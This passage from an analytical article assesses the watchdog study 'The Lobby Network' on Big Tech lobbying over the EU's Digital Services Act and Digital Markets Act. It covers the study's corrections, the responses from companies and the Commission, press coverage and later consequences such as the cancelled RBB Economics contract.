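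The study also provides the evidence on law firms that "The Lobby Network" lacked. At least 34 of the 179 law firms that registered were working on competition issues for gatekeepers or had done so recently. One was Cleary Gottlieb, which defends Google in competition cases and hires a lobbying firm on Google's behalf to influence the DMA.

The researchers later had to correct a central claim in "The Lobby Network", that most participants with ties to Big Tech had failed to disclose them when they registered. In the original version of its article, Corporate Europe Observatory wrote that none of the 66 participants from trade associations with Big Tech funding or members had disclosed such ties. The CCIA then produced documents showing that it had declared its ties. The Commission had left most participants' affiliations out of the files it released to the researchers, and according to the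 correction, many registrants had disclosed theirs.

Silva and colleagues maintain that their conclusions are still accurate, which is fair for the number of participants with ties to gatekeepers, since they worked that out from other sources, but not for the claim that most of those ties were undisclosed. The corrected article still states that none of the lobbying consultancies disclosed an affiliation, but this is based on the same incomplete files, so it is not good evidence that FTI concealed its work for Google.

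## How did companies, the Commission and others respond?

Google, Huawei and Microsoft responded to "The Lobby Network" without disputing its figures, and the European Commission rejected the report's criticism of unequal access. Compass Lexecon did not reply when LobbyControl asked about its work on the DMA. The two groups do not list FTI Consulting among those they contacted before publication.

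### Requests for comment before publication

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl contacted six organisations and one person. The organisations included two economic consultancies, Compass Lexecon and Oxera, and two think tanks, ECIPE (the European Centre for International Political Economy) and the Wilfried Martens Centre, which is affiliated to the European People's Party (EPP). The other two, SME Connect and Allied for Startups, speak for small companies but have Big Tech firms among their members or funders. The person was Eline Chivot, who had left the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank with tech funding, to advise the EPP on digital policy.

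On their web page for the study, Bank and colleagues write that only ECIPE and Allied for Startups had replied by publication. The Wilfried Martens Centre replied later. The page links to all three replies, but the study does not discuss them.

The web page reports a reply from Allied for Startups, but in the full study Bank and colleagues write that the association "never responded" to their requests about its collaboration with Google. Both statements could be true if the reply arrived after they had finished the text, or if it left out the Google relationship. Anyone who reads only the study will still think that Allied for Startups refused to answer.

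Allied for Startups had published its views on the two laws, arguing that startups need the big platforms to reach consumers easily and favouring moderate regulation with a large element of self-regulation. A startup could hold that view without any money from Google. Bank and colleagues answer that many small companies suffer from the platforms, for example through Apple's 30 per cent charge on purchases inside apps, and that the association never criticises its funders. In a later briefing for members of the European Parliament, LobbyControl still lists both Allied for Startups and SME Connect as "astroturfing" associations, groups that pose as independent voices of small business.

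Compass Lexecon's silence is harder to interpret, because LobbyControl had asked about its work on the DMA, and a consultancy may owe its clients confidentiality. Google's role in that work was also already public. Oxera did not answer several requests about its work on the two laws and its collaboration with Google. The European Policy Centre, which is not among the seven, did not answer Corporate Europe Observatory's question about Google's role in the June 2021 event.

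The groups had little reason to ask FTI about its own lobbying, which the study barely mentions, but a better reason to ask about its subsidiary, Compass Lexecon. FTI's register entry may have covered Compass Lexecon, so FTI could have told them whether the label "not registered" was correct.

### What the companies told Reuters

Reuters published the fullest set of company responses on 31 August, the day the report came out. In the Reuters story, *Google, Facebook, Microsoft top EU lobbying spending*, Foo (2021) reports that Google and Huawei both said they submit their lobbying data to the EU register. Microsoft said it tries to be a "constructive and transparent partner" to European policy-makers. Facebook, Apple and Amazon had no immediate comment.

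Pointing to the register is a fair answer on spending, because companies declared their individual figures themselves. It does not answer the other complaint, that organisations with tech funding take part in policy debates as if they were independent. Only Google addressed that complaint, telling Reuters that it has policies to protect the independence of those it sponsors, including "a requirement to disclose funding".

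Google had used the same sentence more than a year earlier, in a June 2020 letter to LobbyControl. It also wrote there that it "is and always has been transparent" about the organisations it funds (Google, 2020). According to Bank and colleagues, however, Google, Amazon, Apple and Facebook added their think tank ties to the register only after the two groups put pressure on them in 2020, and Google's list was still incomplete.

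Google's disclosure rule seems to have worked in some cases and failed in others. The Compass Lexecon study named Google as its client, and the Wilfried Martens Centre advertised a debate on the DMA as "powered by Google". But the Center for Data Innovation did not name its funders for a long time. After questions from the two groups, it named them, including Google, but its policy papers still did not mention the funding. The money reached the centre through its parent organisation, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, so Google may not have thought that its rule applied.

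Neither the Reuters story nor the groups' web page includes a statement from FTI or indicates that anyone asked the firm for one. The lack of a statement is therefore not a sign that FTI accepted the study's account.

### The Commission's defence

A Commission spokesperson told Reuters that the Commission is open to meeting anyone who wants to speak to it, and that it "does not, and will not control who requests meetings". The spokesperson added that it was not for the Commission to comment on lobbyists' strategies.

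This answers only part of the complaint. The Commission cannot control who asks for a meeting, but it decides which requests to accept and whom to invite. Bank and colleagues had objected to the outcome, in which industry had 202 of the 271 top-level meetings on the two laws and civil society had 52. Being open to everyone can produce that outcome without favouritism, because companies can afford to send more people to meetings.

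The study contains some evidence that this happened, although Bank and colleagues do not use it that way. In 2020 the Commission held a consultation, open to anyone, on the New Competition Tool, a proposed power to investigate whole markets that later fed into the DMA. Companies and business associations sent 65 per cent of the submissions, while NGOs, consumer organisations and trade unions together sent about 12 per cent. Business therefore sent more than five submissions for each one from civil society, whereas the ratio in the meetings was just under four to one. The true ratio in the consultation was probably higher, since Bank and colleagues found a representative of a German internet industry association listed under "EU citizens".

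The comparison is rough, because the New Competition Tool would have applied beyond the digital sector and so attracted businesses with no interest in platforms. But it suggests that officials were not adding to the imbalance and may have reduced it slightly. Two officials, Filomena Chirico in Commissioner Thierry Breton's private office and Werner Stengg in Margrethe Vestager's, together had 158 of the 271 contacts. They told the two groups that they had made an extra effort to include civil society, for instance by double-checking the positions of consumer organisations.

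That effort helps the Commission's case on fairness but undermines the spokesperson's argument, because it means officials can and do influence whose views they hear. An earlier exchange suggests the same. In November 2020 ALTER-EU, a coalition that campaigns for stricter lobbying rules, wrote to Vestager to object to a "one-sided meeting with tech companies" at the start of the discussions on platform rules. Prabhat Agarwal, the head of the Commission unit for e-commerce and platforms, replied in *Privileged and unbalanced access by Big Tech lobby* (Agarwal, 2020) that the Commission had tried to reach the whole digital sector and had recently held a roundtable on the two laws for civil society alone.

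The Commission can choose the guests at a roundtable. Agarwal signed the letter on 16 December 2020, one day after the Commission presented its proposals. If "recently" meant the last few weeks, civil society got its own roundtable when the drafts were almost finished.

Agarwal was also much more willing than the spokesperson to discuss lobbying tactics. He wrote that the Commission shared ALTER-EU's concern about "increasingly sophisticated and aggressive tactics". He said Breton had told Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to raise issues openly instead of through proxies, and that Pichai had promised to do so. That exchange took place four months before Compass Lexecon's April panel on the DMA and six months before the European Policy Centre event. The event page named Google as a partner, so whether Google broke the promise depends on how open Breton expected the company to be.

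The disagreement is over the groups' demand for limits on meetings with industry, which the spokesperson effectively refused by saying "will not". Such limits would also affect businesses that wanted stricter rules, such as the hotel association HOTREC and small German online retailers, a drawback the study does not discuss. The groups' other suggestion, that officials seek out small companies, independent academics and civil society groups, avoids this problem. Chirico and Stengg say they were already doing something similar, and the imbalance remained.

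### Reactions in support

The groups published three supportive reactions on their web page. They chose these themselves, so the reactions are not a representative sample of opinion in Brussels.

Agustín Reyna, a director at the consumer organisation BEUC, said that Big Tech was trying to prevent rules that would change how it operates in Europe. BEUC was itself lobbying for strict rules. Reyna's statement also includes a long sentence about how Big Tech tries to "control the narrative" through think tanks, consultancies and academic research. The same sentence appears almost word for word on the web page, so either Reyna borrowed it from the groups or they borrowed it from him. His reaction shows that BEUC agreed with the study, but it is not a separate assessment.

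Alexandra Geese, a Green member of the European Parliament, negotiated the DSA for her political group as a shadow rapporteur. She called the companies' dominance of the debate unacceptable and said, from her own work, that even lawmakers find it difficult to get expert advice from academic institutions that don't take tech funding. That second remark is more useful than her general agreement because it describes how the funding affected someone writing the law. It is still one legislator's experience, and her party wanted tougher rules.

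Tommaso Valletti, a former economist in the Commission's competition department, said that the EU institutions urgently needed to change how they handle lobbying by the tech giants. He had already attacked ECIPE's cost estimate.

### Press coverage and academic use

News coverage focused on spending. DW's *Big Tech tops EU lobbying spending* (2021) opened with Google, Facebook and Microsoft, while Agence Europe's *Technology industry spends big money to influence EU institutions* opened with the €97 million total and the ten largest spenders. Computer Weekly's *Tech sector spends nearly 100m a year lobbying the EU* gave more detail on trade associations and added a comparison with the United States, where Facebook and Amazon were the biggest corporate spenders on lobbying and campaign contributions. Foo mentioned think tanks, trade associations and political parties as channels for the industry's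 message, but did not name FTI, Compass Lexecon or any other consultancy.

Foo also repeated the study's claim that tech outspends every other sector, which the study's own data do not establish. The academic paper *Platform lobbying* (Gorwa, Lechowski and Schneiß, 2024) later cited the study, along with two other watchdog publications, for the statement that technology has become the biggest lobbying sector in the EU and the United States. It also cited the study for the idea that tech funding can make researchers and organisations dependent on the companies, but neither citation is independent confirmation.

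Gorwa and colleagues examine how platforms tried to influence the DSA between 2019 and 2022. They sort the methods into five types: direct access to policy-makers, coalitions, mobilising users, public relations and funding. Their evidence comes from freedom of information requests, the Transparency Register and research by watchdog groups. They warn that watchdogs tend to write more about cases where companies seem to have got their way than about cases where policy-makers turned them down.

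The warning matters more for the examples of consultancies and think tanks in "The Lobby Network" than for its spending total. Bank and colleagues did not choose the 612 organisations in their count on the basis of success, so this kind of selection can hardly have affected the total. But they chose the examples to illustrate influence. The Compass Lexecon case shows that Google's consultants reached lawmakers, but not that any lawmaker changed position as a result.

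Gorwa and colleagues also caution against treating big budgets as proof of power. Most large platforms have their headquarters outside the EU and contribute less to European economies than local competitors, which may put them at a disadvantage with governments. Similarly, Bank and colleagues suggest that tech companies spend so much partly because they are newcomers without the close ties that German carmakers, for example, have with the German government.

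### The cancelled Commission contract

Two years after the study, the groups won a dispute with the Commission over its hiring of another economic consultancy, RBB Economics, to evaluate one of its merger control tools. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *We won! Commission cancels contract with Google's ally*, RBB had a close relationship with Google and had lobbied against key parts of the DMA. The groups complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in the EU institutions. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry, and the Commission then announced it would drop RBB.

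Corporate Europe Observatory calls the cancellation "a direct result" of its complaint. The order of events makes that plausible, but the claim comes from the group's own newsletter, which asks for support and does not give the Commission's reasons. A complaint alone was evidently not enough, since the Commission kept its contract with the asset manager BlackRock for advice on sustainable investment after the group made a similar complaint about it in 2020.

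"The Lobby Network" does not mention RBB, and the cancellation followed a separate complaint about a specific contract. The objection to RBB was that the Commission was paying a firm with ties to Google for advice on its own merger policy, whereas the objection to Compass Lexecon was that Google was paying it to criticise a draft law.

Allied for Startups also had to correct its register entry after a formal complaint from the two groups, four years after the 2021 study had drawn attention to the association. LobbyControl (2025) reported that it had understated its lobbying budget for years.

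The study's influence on the two laws is harder to trace. The Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed on the DSA in April 2022, less than eight months after publication. But both laws were already well advanced by August 2021, and many other groups and companies were lobbying on them, so the timing alone does not show that the study changed the final texts.
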